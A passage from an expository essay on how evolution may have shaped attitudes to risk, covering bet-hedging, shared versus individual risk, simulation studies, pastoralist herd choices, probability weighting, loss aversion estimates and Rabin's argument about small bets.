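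R − (M + αC), where α = −ln(1 − p)/p

The factor α is the number of individual deaths that do as much damage as one death in a disaster.

| Share of carriers killed by one disaster | Weight of each death, compared with an individual death |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005 |
| 10% | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.39 |
| 60% | 1.53 |
| 90% | 2.56 |
| 99% | 4.65 |
| 100% | unbounded |

A disaster that comes every 20 years on average and kills 60 percent of the carriers gives each animal a 3 percent yearly risk of dying in it, but it slows the lineage's growth as much as an individual yearly risk of about 4.6 percent would. When an animal dies alone in a large lineage, the share killed, p, is close to zero and the weight is close to 1, so the death counts about once. Even a disaster that kills half the carriers makes each death count less than one and a half times as much, so the shared part of a risk has to be very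 severe before it justifies much extra caution.

For a shared danger to favor one lineage over another, the risk of dying from it must also depend on behavior. A winter that kills 60 percent of careful and careless animals alike slows the growth of both lineages equally.

McNamara and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between driving and flying. Car crashes kill travelers independently, while a plane crash kills everyone on board. A gene sets the probability that each of its carriers takes the plane. If the plane is ten times safer, the gene that spreads best makes 90 percent of its carriers fly and 10 percent drive. Each driver would be safer flying, but the drivers keep the lineage going if the plane crashes.

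The paper suggests this as a possible origin of people's dread of disasters with many victims. After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which by one estimate caused almost 1,600 extra road deaths. The explanation fits modern passengers poorly, though, because strangers on a plane carry no more of a traveler's rare genes than strangers elsewhere. McNamara and his co-authors accept that avoiding planes makes evolutionary sense only for someone traveling with a large proportion of their close relatives.

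The model fits small groups of early humans better, as long as few people moved between them. While a gene is new, most of its carriers are relatives, so a disaster that destroys their group also destroys most of the lineage. If people often move between groups, the carriers spread out, and the loss of one group becomes closer to an individual risk. Bad weather that affects every group is still a shared risk.

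### A dispute about timing

Whether shared risk carries an extra penalty also depends on how suddenly it strikes. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, describe a 2013 model by Robatto and Szentes in which births and deaths happen continuously and animals of all ages face the same rates. Suppose a lineage spends half its time growing at 2 percent a year and half at 8 percent, compounded continuously. It ends up exactly as large as one that grows at a steady 5 percent. Growth rates of this kind are already logarithms of growth factors, so their ordinary average determines long-run growth, and variation around that average doesn't reduce it.

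*On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017) distinguishes such gradual variation from natural disasters, which reduce a population instantly. In its model, the best attitude to gradual variation in birth and death rates is the same whether the risk is shared or individual, but for disasters it is best to tolerate shared risk less than individual risk. This agrees with the calculation by McNamara and colleagues, in which a disaster is also a sudden drop.

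Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, found that the distinction between individual and aggregate risk generally returns, even without disasters, once fertility or mortality depends on age. In their models, individual risk is usually better to face than aggregate risk. Models with age differences are more realistic because animals have to grow up before they can breed. A bad season can do lasting damage by hitting a whole generation at breeding age.

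Robson and Robalino think theory alone cannot settle the matter, and they turn to experiments that Oprea and Robalino published in 2024. Each participant decided how many boxes to stack, up to 50. A laser then fired at a random height. The participant earned nothing if it hit the stack and a fixed sum per box if it missed. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25 boxes, but people playing alone stacked 19.5 on average.

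Participants took less risk when their choice also set the stacks of 30 other people facing the same laser. They were also more careful when they chose only for themselves but shared the laser with 30 others, so reluctance to gamble with other people's money probably isn't the only reason for the caution. The extra caution disappeared when the experimenters hung the participant's stack from the ceiling, so that a shot that was bad for the others tended to be good for the participant.

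Risk-taking fell in the first of these shared tasks by about as much as the recorded difference between men and women. Standard economic theory doesn't predict this drop, since each person's own chances were the same in every version, so the result counts in favor of Robson's idea. Still, the participants were playing for money alongside people from outside their lineage. Robson and Robalino suggest that evolution may have left people with a rule of thumb that also operates in small groups. That is possible, but a dislike of losing together could have other origins.

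Philosophers also debate how far evolution explains human attitudes to risk. Okasha connected the two in a 2007 article, *Rational choice, risk aversion and evolution*, and Schulz replied in *Risky business* (2008).

### Small populations

Okasha also presents two approximate formulas by John Gillespie for how much variance in offspring number reduces fitness at each extreme. N is the population size.

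individual risk: fitness ≈ mean − variance/N

shared risk: fitness ≈ mean − variance/2

The formula for shared risk is the earlier approximation of the geometric mean, with the mean set to 1. To apply it to the risky forager, we divide the offspring numbers by their mean, which gives 0.2 and 1.8, with a variance of 0.64. The formula then gives 0.68, not far from the true value of 0.6.

With individual risk, the same forager loses about 6 percent of its fitness in a population of 10 and less than 0.1 percent in a population of 1,000. The penalty exists because the animals compete for a limited number of places. Kolodny and Stern (2017) give an example with two animals in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*. Each offspring comes from one of the two, with a probability proportional to that animal's payoff. In the example, a cautious animal always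 gets a payoff of 10, and a gambler is equally likely to get 5 or 15. The cautious animal's chance of being the parent is 10/15 when the gambler loses and 10/25 when it wins. This averages 53 percent, although both animals have the same average payoff. In a large population, one gambler's luck hardly changes the competition, so the cautious animal's advantage nearly disappears.

Kolodny and Stern simulated populations of 10 to 1,000 animals, half of them cautious and half gamblers, with these same payoffs and one choice per lifetime. The cautious type took over in 53 to 56 percent of the runs at every population size. Selection is weaker in a larger population, but it also has more generations to act before either type takes over, and the two effects roughly cancel. The gamblers still won almost half the time, so knowing which strategy has the advantage doesn't help much in predicting what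 any single species will have evolved.

Kolodny and Stern contrast their result with earlier simulations in which population size did matter. In those simulations, each agent inherited its chance of winning a single gamble, a number between 0 and 1. The prize was larger when the chance was smaller, so every gamble had an average payoff of 1, and an agent that lost had no offspring. One offspring in a hundred received a new number at random. After 950 generations, populations of 100 had an average winning chance of 0.69, compared with the 0.5 expected from random drift. A clear preference for safer gambles evolved only in populations of fewer than 1,000, and populations of 5,000 or 10,000 showed little or none.

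Large populations did become cautious if they consisted of small groups, with about 150 agents or fewer in each. With 128 groups of 128 agents, the preference for safety evolved even when half of each group moved elsewhere each generation. But the agents competed only with members of their own group, which probably explains much of this result. If a lucky gambler's offspring could fill empty places in other groups, the gambler would benefit more from its luck.

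The preference for safety depended on the stakes being high and the gamble rare. It weakened when each agent also received a guaranteed payoff, so that losing no longer meant having no offspring. It also faded when agents repeated the gamble several times in a lifetime, though more slowly in the smallest populations. The researchers gave competition for mates as an example of a rare gamble with high stakes. They did not regard the result as bet-hedging, because each agent gambled only once and the safe choice had the same average payoff as the risky ones, so agents gave up no average payoff by choosing it.

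Mutation may explain why the two sets of simulations disagree. Kolodny and Stern let two fixed types compete until one had taken over. In the other simulations, one offspring in a hundred got a random new strategy, and mutation at that rate can easily outweigh a penalty that shrinks with population size.

### One choice or many

In 2019 simulations by Haaland and colleagues, a safe choice always yielded 1.8, while a variable one yielded 0.2 or 3.8 with equal chance, for a higher average of 2. The populations held up to 5,000 individuals and ran for 2,000 seasons. The researchers varied how many times individuals chose before reproducing and how closely different individuals' outcomes matched.

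When all individuals shared the same luck and made one choice per lifetime, the populations evolved to play safe, which is bet-hedging in the strict sense. When each individual's luck was independent, they evolved to gamble however many choices a lifetime contained, even though half of the gamblers hardly reproduced when there was only one choice. The simulation directly shows that an outcome can be disastrous for an animal without being disastrous for its genes.

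Repeating the choice had a similar effect, because good and bad payoffs added up within a life. The geometric mean of the variable strategy's payoff per choice shows this, even when luck is fully shared:

| Choices before reproducing | Variable strategy | Safe strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 1.80 |

With five choices the two strategies are almost equal, and with ten the simulated populations gambled nearly all the time. Haaland and his co-authors conclude that bet-hedging is unlikely to explain the everyday feeding preferences of animals, which make many such choices before they breed. Kolodny and Stern also found that caution had no measurable advantage by ten choices per lifetime.

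Bet-hedging has more scope in decisions that an animal makes once or a few times and whose results depend on the weather, such as when to migrate or how many eggs to lay. A large clutch may produce more surviving young on average, but a smaller one does much better in a year when spring comes late for the whole population. Bet-hedging matters less for these decisions in a long-lived species, because a parent that fails in one season can try again in the next.

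### The offspring that a dead animal would have had

An animal that eats poorly today can make up for it tomorrow if it is still alive, but it can't recover from death, which makes death an absorbing loss for the animal itself. Food adds up over a lifetime, whereas the chance of surviving a period is the product of the chances of surviving each day in it. A 1 percent risk of death on each of 100 days leaves an animal with a 37 percent chance of living through all of them.

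An animal that dies loses all its future offspring, so death is a serious loss even without any argument about variance. Suppose that an animal can expect to have 4 more offspring. A 1 percent risk of death reduces that number by 0.01 × 4, or 0.04. If a meal adds 0.01 expected offspring, the animal should accept that risk only for more than four meals. This calculation uses the ordinary average, and it holds when each animal's risk is completely independent and the population is enormous. The equation of McNamara and colleagues also subtracts individual deaths from growth without any extra weight.

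The loss from death is large but finite. A risk of 0.1 percent lowers the same animal's expected offspring by 0.004, which is less than one meal adds, so the animal should take the risk. If a single animal's death counted as a zero in the geometric mean, no amount of food could justify even the smallest avoidable risk of death. An animal that followed this rule would never leave its shelter to look for food, and it would starve.

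The expected loss from a risk of death depends on how much reproduction lies ahead. An old animal that expects only half an offspring more loses 0.005 expected offspring from the 1 percent risk, or half a meal. The timing of births also matters. Robson and Robalino explain that later births count for less in a growing population, because earlier offspring have already begun to multiply. If the 4 expected offspring arrive one a year, starting next year, and the population grows by 10 percent a year, together they are worth about 3.2 offspring born today. The expected loss from the 1 percent risk is then about 0.03.

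Death outweighs a meal here because it takes away more offspring than a meal adds. The calculation gives equal weight to losses and gains of the same size, so a 1 percent chance of gaining 4 extra offspring would exactly balance a 1 percent chance of losing 4. The asymmetry comes from what animals usually encounter, since one attack can end all future reproduction but one meal cannot double it. The calculation doesn't show that pain must be stronger than pleasure.

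### Hunger, plenty and contests

Okasha distinguishes bet-hedging from another source of caution, the diminishing returns of food. Each additional unit usually adds less to an animal's reproduction than the one before. Suppose the number of offspring is the square root of the units of food. The safe forager, with 5 units, then has about 2.24 offspring, while the risky one, with 1 or 9 units, has 1 or 3, an average of 2. Safety now raises average reproduction, so selection favors it even if each animal's coin is tossed separately and the population is very large. The advantage appears within a single generation, because the ninth unit of food adds less to reproduction than the second.

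These causes of caution should lead to different behavior. Bet-hedging should depend on whether other carriers run the same risk at the same time. Caution that protects future reproduction should weaken as an animal has fewer offspring left to produce, and caution that comes from diminishing returns should change with how much the animal has already eaten.

Hunger can reverse that last kind of caution. Haaland and colleagues point out that while an animal is still short of the food it needs to survive, each additional unit is more valuable than the last. If Okasha's forager needs 6 units to live through the night, the safe choice of 5 means certain death and the gamble gives it an even chance of survival, so it should gamble to avoid death. They report that experiments in a range of species have largely supported this prediction, although the results are inconsistent.

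Contests for the chance to breed can have the same effect. In some of Kolodny and Stern's simulations, only the animals with the highest payoffs reproduced, and finishing well above the threshold brought no extra benefit. When the top 75 percent bred, the cautious animals, which always received 10, always qualified. When only the top 10 percent bred, nearly all the parents were gamblers that had won 15. Kolodny and Stern mention red deer and wild turkeys as species in which a small share of the males fathers the young.

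*Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* also found risk-taking in simulations where more types competed in a finite population. It suggests that the risk aversion common in laboratory studies may have survived for other reasons, such as a link with other traits useful in competition.

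## How herders' choices link fitness to preferences

Selection acts on what animals do, so it can favor caution only through something that affects their choices, such as a want, an expectation or a reflex. Michael Price and the anthropologist James Holland Jones proposed in 2020 that evolution left people pessimistic about the odds. Their main example is a decision that herders make in the dry north of Kenya.

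### Goats and camels

Goat herds there grow about three times as fast as camel herds, even after allowing for the many goats that die in droughts. Herders who own enough goats still trade some for camels. Price and Jones estimate that households with mixed herds, mostly of camels, have a nearly 70 percent chance of lasting in the long run, compared with 0.4 percent for households with only goats.

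These percentages come from a computer model, not from counts of real households. *A Model of Herd Composition That Maximises Household Viability* (Mace, 1988) describes the model, which Mace developed with Alasdair Houston. In the model, droughts occur at random, and each female animal's chances of giving birth or dying depend on rainfall. A household needs the produce of about 80 female goats or ten female camels. If its herd yields less, the household has to sell or slaughter breeding females, and it drops out when none are left.

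Only 0.4 percent of households that start with 80 goats and never buy camels remain after 50 years. Under the best policy, roughly 60 percent remain, with about 30 percent dropping out in the first ten years and about 0.3 percent each year later on. That is a little below Price and Jones's figure, but the contrast with the goats-only households is just as stark.

A household with wealth equivalent to fewer than about 84 goats does best to keep only goats, while a richer one does best to put most of its wealth into camels. A household whose herd is too small to live on has to sell animals every year, and only goats breed fast enough to outpace those sales, provided that no drought comes. Keeping as many camels as possible works best over two or three years, but over decades it leaves many poor households stuck with slowly shrinking herds.

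In *Pastoralist herd compositions in unpredictable environments* (1990), Mace then compared the model with data from camel-keeping groups. Herders in the region do shift sharply toward camels above a critical level of wealth. Some households among the Gabbra, who are nomadic herders, also keep rams away from their ewes, which then have fewer lambs but live longer. Only relatively wealthy households do this, as a model of long-term survival predicts.

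This is fairly good evidence that herders try to keep their households going rather than produce as much as possible, but much weaker evidence about evolution. In the model, herders choose their animals consciously, and someone who has watched a neighbor lose every goat in a drought can learn to buy camels without any inherited pessimism. The model also maximizes the chance of never running out of animals, not the growth of the herd, so it illustrates avoiding an absorbing loss better than it illustrates the geometric mean.

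The model conflicts with one of Jones's predictions. In Stanford University's *Evolutionary theory of economic decisions*, Jones expects very poor people to be "especially risk-averse" because they are closest to losing everything, whereas Mace concludes that in extreme poverty the most rational options may involve substantial risks. Both could be right at different levels of poverty, because a bad year can ruin a household just above the minimum, while playing safe may ruin one below it. Benoît de Courson, Willem Frankenhuis and Daniel Nettle tested this idea in 2024 and stated the result in their study's title, *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*.

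### Why animals want food rather than offspring

Price and Jones start by asking why animals want food, safety and mates when only descendants count in evolution. Robson and Robalino explain this by comparing evolution to the owner of a firm, who sets the incentives, and the animal to the manager, who knows the day-to-day conditions. An animal can see where food is today, but its inherited wants reflect what helped thousands of its ancestors, which it could never find out for itself.

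Counting offspring would be a poor guide because an animal has so few. In an example from Robson and Robalino, option A gives two offspring with probability 2/3 and otherwise one, while option B gives two with probability 1/3 and otherwise one. An animal that tries each option once and then commits to whichever gave more, tossing a coin if they tie, will settle on A only two thirds of the time and can expect 1.56 offspring. An animal with an inherited taste for A always chooses it and can expect 1.67. After 20 generations, that difference makes the second animal's lineage about four times as large as the first's.

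Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, adds an analogy with chess programs. A program can't calculate every line to the end of the game, so it gives each piece a score that reflects how much such pieces usually contribute to winning. Scores also save effort. To choose correctly between any two of 100 foods, an animal would need 4,950 instructions, one for each pair, but only 100 scores.

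### Pessimism about the odds

In Price and Jones's model, food and other resources affect survival and fertility, which in turn determine how fast a lineage grows. The animal's preferences reflect only the first of these steps. It therefore judges a gamble by the average number of offspring it would produce, ignoring how variation from year to year slows the lineage's growth, and so is too optimistic about risky options. Price and Jones suggest that selection corrected this error by giving bad outcomes more weight than their real probability warrants, which they call pessimistic probability weighting.

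The method comes from an economic theory called rank-dependent expected utility. The theory ranks outcomes from best to worst, and θ is the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. A weighting function w replaces each θ with w(θ), and an outcome's weight is the amount it adds to w(θ). The chooser is pessimistic if w(θ) is never larger than θ.

Okasha's risky forager has an even chance of nine offspring or one. If w(θ) is θ², the better outcome has a weight of (½)², or 0.25, and the worse one has the remaining 0.75. The gamble is then worth 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3, which equals its geometric mean. An animal with these weights would correctly choose a sure five offspring over the gamble, but refuse a sure two.

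This match is partly luck, because other gambles need other weights:

| Even chance of | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Weight on the better outcome that gives the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 or 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.475 |
| 9 or 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 0.25 |
| 4 or 0.25 | 2.13 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 4 or 0.01 | 2.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 4 or 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

The probability is one half in every row, so no single weighting function can be right for all five gambles. Price and Jones prove only that there should be some pessimism, and they accept that the best degree depends on the environment.

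The proof relies on an approximation that holds only when fertility and survival vary slightly, so it supports mild pessimism about ordinary variation but doesn't cover zeros. Jones made a separate and less formal argument when he told Stanford University that "a general aversion to zeros" leads to pessimism. The last row of the table shows why that argument is appealing.

The result also depends on the risk being shared. The model varies the average fertility of all animals with the same genotype, which one animal's bad luck hardly changes. Pessimism about individual risks would leave an animal with fewer offspring, and the same is true of the herders if their lineage has members in many households.

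Experiments on people only partly fit the theory. Jones expects people to undervalue long shots, but in an experiment that Preston and Baratta published in 1948, people bidding for lotteries gave too much weight to chances below about one in ten. Many later estimates show the same pattern. Price and Jones reply that the usual experiments don't separate how people weigh probabilities from how they value the prizes. The objection is reasonable, but it also makes their own theory harder to test.

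### When other members of the population do badly

McNamara had already found a different way, in 1995, to describe the best choice as a distortion of probabilities. As Okasha explains, the type with the highest long-run growth behaves as if it maximized its average number of offspring, but with altered probabilities for the states of the environment:

altered probability of a state ∝ true probability ÷ average offspring number in the whole population in that state

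States in which the population does badly therefore count as more probable than they are.

*Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2023) gives an example in which a safe option always yields 2 offspring. A risky option yields 5 to everyone who chooses it in good years and 1 in bad years, and good and bad years are equally likely. The population grows fastest if two thirds of its members take the risk, which gives an average of 4 offspring per member in good years and 4/3 in bad years.

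Dividing ½ by 4 gives 0.125, and dividing ½ by 4/3 gives 0.375. Scaling these to add up to one gives altered probabilities of 0.25 for a good year and 0.75 for a bad one. With these probabilities, the risky option is worth 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2, the same as the safe one, so neither has an advantage and the mixture can persist. With the true probabilities, the risky option is worth 3, so everyone would take it.

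McNamara's distortion can favor an option that an animal cautious about its own outcomes would reject. Suppose a third option yields 1 offspring in good years and 2.4 in bad ones. Its true average is only 1.7, and it is more variable than the safe option. But at the altered odds its average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2.4 = 2.05, so a lineage grows slightly faster if a few of its members choose it. Those members help the lineage because they do well when the others do badly.

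Heller and Nehama object that an animal could follow McNamara's rule only if it knew what the rest of the population was doing, and they think such knowledge was implausible for most of our evolutionary past. In the example, the right probability for a bad year would be one half if everyone played safe and five in six if everyone gambled.

### The advantage of mixed temperaments

Heller and Nehama's own solution doesn't require this knowledge. They let members of a population differ in how much they dislike shared risk. Suppose a safe option yields 1 offspring and a risky one yields 4 or 0.25, with equal chance. If everyone has the same attitude to risk, everyone makes the same choice, and the long-run growth factor is 1 either way. If half the population is willing to take the risk and the other half isn't, the average is 2.5 offspring in good generations and 0.625 in bad ones, and the growth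 factor rises to 1.25. After 10 good and 10 bad generations, the mixed population is about 87 times as large as the uniform one.

They also calculate how widely attitudes should vary. The boldest members should value a shared gamble at its arithmetic mean, which is 2.125 here. The most cautious should value it at its harmonic mean (one divided by the average of 1/x), which is about 0.47. Everybody should take the safe option if it is worth more than the arithmetic mean and gamble if it is worth less than the harmonic mean. In between, the population should split.

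Economists often measure caution with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. It is 0 for someone who looks only at the average, 1 for someone who values outcomes by their logarithm, and 2 for someone who uses the harmonic mean. Heller and Nehama found in numerical tests that a population whose coefficients are spread evenly from 0 to 2 grows almost as fast as possible. They consider this spread a reasonably good fit to the differences that researchers have measured among people.

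This counts against the idea that evolution should have settled on one best level of caution. Valuing outcomes by their logarithm is best only if everyone has to be alike. But the benefit goes to a lineage that keeps producing both bold and timid members. If boldness and timidity bred true in separate lineages, each would have a long-run growth factor of 1 in the example, and so would the two together. Heller and Nehama also allow only one risky option per generation, which everyone faces at the same time, and everyday choices are rarely like that.

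### Whether utility is a feeling

Economists use "utility" for whatever a chooser appears to maximize. Robson asked in 2001 whether evolved utility is hedonic, meaning that it consists of pleasure and displeasure, and mostly concluded that it is. Some of the evidence came from a card game that Antoine Bechara and colleagues studied in 1997. Two decks gave small gains with occasional moderate losses, and made money on average. Two others gave larger gains but occasional very large losses, and lost money on average.

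Healthy players began to prefer the good decks before they could explain why, and by then their skin's electrical conductance changed in reaction to the bad ones. People with damage to a particular part of the frontal lobes had no such reaction, and they kept choosing the bad decks even after they understood why those decks were bad. Robson takes this to mean that emotion is necessary for choosing well, at least in such situations.

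The experiment suggests that good choices depend on a bodily signal as well as on reasoning. But a change in skin conductance doesn't show how the player felt, and Robson describes the bias as unconscious and says only that it may be emotional. The players also didn't need any special sensitivity to losses to avoid the bad decks, which were worse even on an ordinary average.

Robson also describes recordings that Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz made from monkeys' brains in 1999. The monkeys preferred reward A to B and B to C. When the choice was between B and C, many neurons in one area responded more to the signal for B. When it was between A and B, the same neurons responded to A much as they had to B, and to B much as they had to C. Their response to a reward depended on what else was on offer, so it wasn't a fixed measure of the reward's worth. Robson compares this to a voltmeter, which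 has to be set to the right range to give an accurate reading.

Robson and Robalino (2025) are more guarded. They distinguish utility that merely describes choices from "substantive" utility, which is measurable brain activity that drives choices. They argue that utility is at least substantive. They also mention the further claim that it is pleasure, but only as a tentative suggestion from Robson's work with Larry Samuelson. Their caution seems right to me, because the neural evidence shows that the activity guides choice but doesn't show what it feels like.

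### Values, probabilities and rules

An animal can refuse the forager's gamble, an even chance of nine offspring or one, for different reasons. It might value offspring by the logarithm of their number, so that the ninth adds much less than the second. It might value each one equally but treat the bad outcome as three times as likely as the good one. Or it might stay in the safe patch out of inherited habit, without comparing the options.

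Okasha retells a story by Hansson that shows the difference between how much someone values an outcome and their attitude to risk. A professional gambler prefers one copy of a book to a coin toss for three copies or none. An economist concludes that the gambler dislikes risk, but the gambler replies that nobody needs three copies of the same book. Orthodox economists reject the distinction, because for them utility only describes choices and doesn't explain them. But the distinction matters when we ask what evolved in animals, because the answer has to explain their choices.

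Price and Jones get altered probabilities because they assume that an animal's values can't reflect variation over time. If those values could change instead, logarithmic values would produce the right choices for a uniform lineage facing shared risk. *Risk Aversion in Non-Ergodic Systems* (2024) has a similar restriction. Its agents maximize expected value, and only their subjective probabilities mutate and undergo selection. They come to behave as if they were risk averse, but in this model only changes in those probabilities could make them do so. According to the paper's discussion section, risk aversion may also have other sources.

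Following a rule can have the same effect as weighing values and probabilities. Robson describes a model by Theodore Bergstrom in which squirrels gather nuts for a winter of unknown length. Gathering is dangerous, so a squirrel that gathers enough for a long winter has a one-half chance of surviving the autumn. One that gathers enough for only a short winter has a three-quarters chance, but it starves if the winter is long. If one winter in ten is long, the lineage does best when each squirrel has a 30 percent chance of gathering enough for a long winter, even though most of the squirrels will die when one comes. To behave this way, the squirrels need only an inherited tendency to vary.

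Each squirrel has to vary independently of the others. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) restates a model by Brennan and Lo in which a type inherits a probability of choosing each action, and notes that mixing doesn't protect the type if all its members make the same choice in any one generation. In Heller and Nehama's example, one coin toss for the whole population would leave the growth factor at 1, while separate tosses would raise it to 1.25. This is the same gain as in a population of bold and timid animals, even though every animal now has the same temperament.

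Experiments can sometimes tell mechanisms apart. If the chance of nine offspring rises to 90 percent, an animal with logarithmic values treats the gamble as worth about 7.2 offspring, and one that squares its probabilities treats it as worth about 7.5, so only the first would prefer a sure 7.3. A fixed rule should fail in unfamiliar surroundings, where an animal that can compare values might still choose well. But growth calculations rank choices by their effect on a lineage, so two mechanisms that lead to the same choices in the situations an animal meets have the same growth rate, apart from the effect of the resources each one uses.

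## What people's refusal of small bets shows

Many people turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, even though the bet would gain them $5 on average. Psychologists usually attribute this to loss aversion. If loss aversion arose because growth is multiplicative, it should be strong when a loss would take a large part of what someone owns and nearly absent when the loss is small. This prediction is fairly easy to check because researchers have measured loss aversion many times.

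### How much more losses weigh

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described loss aversion in *Prospect Theory* (1979). In their theory, people judge gains and losses against a reference point, usually what they have now. The loss aversion coefficient is the weight of a loss divided by the weight of an equal gain. Someone with a coefficient of 2 gives a $100 loss the same weight as a $200 gain, so if nothing else affects the choice, they won't risk $100 on a fair coin unless they could win at least $200.

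Tversky and Kahneman put the loss aversion coefficient at 2.25 in 1992. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Healthcare Economist (2024) lists two smaller reviews with lower results. A review of 17 studies of financial lotteries gave 1.31, and a review of 33 studies of brand choice gave 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model.

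A large team also repeated the questions from the 1979 paper with more than 4,000 people in 19 countries. According to IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020), people answered nearly all of them as participants had in the 1970s. Most of those questions concern other parts of the theory, such as the appeal of certainty, so the result supports prospect theory in general more than it supports any particular coefficient.

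Researchers dispute how general the effect is. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, argues that it appears mostly when the stakes are material and when refusing the bet isn't simply the status quo. Participants also look more loss averse when the experimenter offers them larger gains than losses. Chapman and colleagues (2024) classed about a quarter of students in laboratory samples as gain seeking, meaning that they weigh gains more than losses. The share was substantially larger outside such samples.

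So a coefficient near 2 is a reasonable summary of the average in published experiments, but it isn't a constant of human nature.

### What logarithmic growth would demand

Suppose that someone with wealth W wants to maximize its long-run growth and considers an even chance of losing L or winning G. The bet raises the average logarithm of wealth if

(W + G)(W − L) > W², or G > L × W/(W − L)

A growth maximizer with $100,000 will risk $100 on a coin flip if the win exceeds about $100.10. A person with a loss aversion coefficient of 2 demands $200. The extra amount required for taking the risk is about 10 cents for the growth maximizer and $100 for the loss-averse person, or about a thousand times as much.

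The ratio W/(W − L) reaches 2 only when L is half of W. To match Brown and colleagues' mean of 1.955, a single toss would have to put 49 percent of a person's wealth at stake. Matching even the lowest of the estimates above, 1.31, would take 24 percent. The bets in most experiments are far smaller than that for most participants, so growth in total wealth can't explain why people refuse them.

### Rabin's argument about small bets

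*Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) shows that the problem extends beyond the logarithm to any way of valuing total wealth in which each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before. Someone who values wealth this way and refuses a small favorable bet at every level of wealth must also refuse large bets that almost anyone would accept.

Take an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11. Refusing it means that the next 11 dollars are worth no more, all together, than the last 10. The value of a dollar must therefore fall by at least one eleventh over each stretch of 21 dollars, from the bottom of the possible loss to the top of the possible gain. If the person refuses at every level of wealth, this happens again over the next 21 dollars, and the next. A dollar is then worth about 1 percent as much to them when they are $1,000 richer. Adding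 up the shrinking values gives

21 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 21 × 11 = 231

So all the money they could ever win is worth no more to them than 231 times what one dollar is worth to them now. They would have to refuse any 50-50 bet that could lose them $231, even if the prize were a billion dollars. Rabin's more exact calculation lowers that loss to $100.

The table compares some of his results with the choices that maximize logarithmic growth. The middle column is the wealth at which the two sides of the inequality above are equal.

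| Even chance of | A growth maximizer accepts if wealth exceeds | Someone who refuses at every wealth must also refuse, whatever the prize, an even chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| losing $10 or winning $11 | $110 | $100 |
| losing $100 or winning $110 | $1,100 | $1,000 |
| losing $100 or winning $105 | $2,100 | $2,000 |
| losing $1,000 or winning $1,050 | $21,000 | $20,000 |
| losing $10,000 or winning $12,500 | $50,000 | $60,000 |

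Logarithmic growth avoids the absurd conclusions in the last column because someone who maximizes it doesn't refuse small bets at every level of wealth. For the same reason, it can't explain why people who own far more than $1,100 turn down the second bet.

Rabin's argument holds even if people refuse such bets only below some level of wealth. Suppose someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 whenever they have less than $350,000, and that above that level each extra dollar is worth no more to them than the last. At $340,000, they must then refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

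Rabin thinks loss aversion is the better explanation, because it depends on changes in wealth rather than total wealth. It also explains a pattern Samuelson discussed in 1963. Many people would refuse a single bet with an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200, yet almost anyone would accept a package of 100 such bets, which yields $5,000 on average and has a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money. A loss-averse person can refuse the single bet and accept the package, but a growth maximizer with more than $200 would accept even the single bet.

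People who judge bets one at a time in this way should also take less risk when they see their results more often, since they see more losses. Economists call this myopic loss aversion. Goossens (2025) tested it with much greater statistical power than almost all earlier studies and found it in every condition, including those with compounding returns and longer investment horizons. Someone who knows the odds and maximizes long-run growth has no reason to invest less just because results arrive more often.

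### Smaller stocks and larger stakes

A defender of the growth explanation can say that total wealth is the wrong quantity to consider. Perhaps people treat the cash in their pocket, or a forager treats the day's food, as all that can grow. Experiments with Danish adults give some support to the idea about cash, since they suggest that people largely ignore their other wealth when they judge a bet. *Asset Integration and Narrow Framing* examines the same question with a representative panel of Dutch households.

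A growth maximizer would demand $200 for risking $100 only if they were thinking of a stock of exactly $200. The same person would then risk $10 for a win of $10.53 but demand $600 before risking $150. Someone with a loss-aversion coefficient of 2 would demand $20 and $300 for those bets. If a small stock explains the refusals, then, the ratio of the required win to the possible loss should be close to 1 for small stakes and climb steeply for large ones.

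Collins's point that loss aversion mostly appears with material stakes fits this prediction to some extent. But the explanation still doesn't easily account for someone who refuses a small bet when they have $200 in their pocket and $99,800 in the bank. They can refill the pocket tomorrow, so treating the cash as all they have makes their wealth grow more slowly. A mental habit of counting only the cash might well explain the refusal, but the explanation would then be the habit, which doesn't maximize growth.

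Another reply is that evolution shaped the rule when the stakes were larger. Li, Kenrick and colleagues (2012), in *Economic Decision Biases and Fundamental Motivations*, suggest that our ancestors often had barely enough food to survive, so losing some could mean starvation, while gaining more mattered less. If half their food was often at risk, weighing losses twice as heavily as gains would have been about right, and people today might apply the same rule to $100.

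This could be true, but it is hard to test, because one can choose an ancestral stake to match any coefficient. A store with 24 percent at risk would give a coefficient of 1.31, and one with 56 percent at risk would give 2.25. It also isn't clear that caution is the best policy near starvation. Haaland and colleagues point out that an animal that will starve tonight on its current food should gamble, and Mace's model favors risk for the poorest herders. The risk would also have to threaten many members of a lineage at once to carry any extra weight in the lineage's geometric mean.

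### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters has a more ambitious version of the growth explanation, which he calls ergodicity economics. A quantity is ergodic if its average over many parallel cases equals its average over time in a single case. In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (Peters, 2019), he argues that economic theory wrongly assumes this equality, and that people's caution makes sense once we consider how their wealth grows over time.

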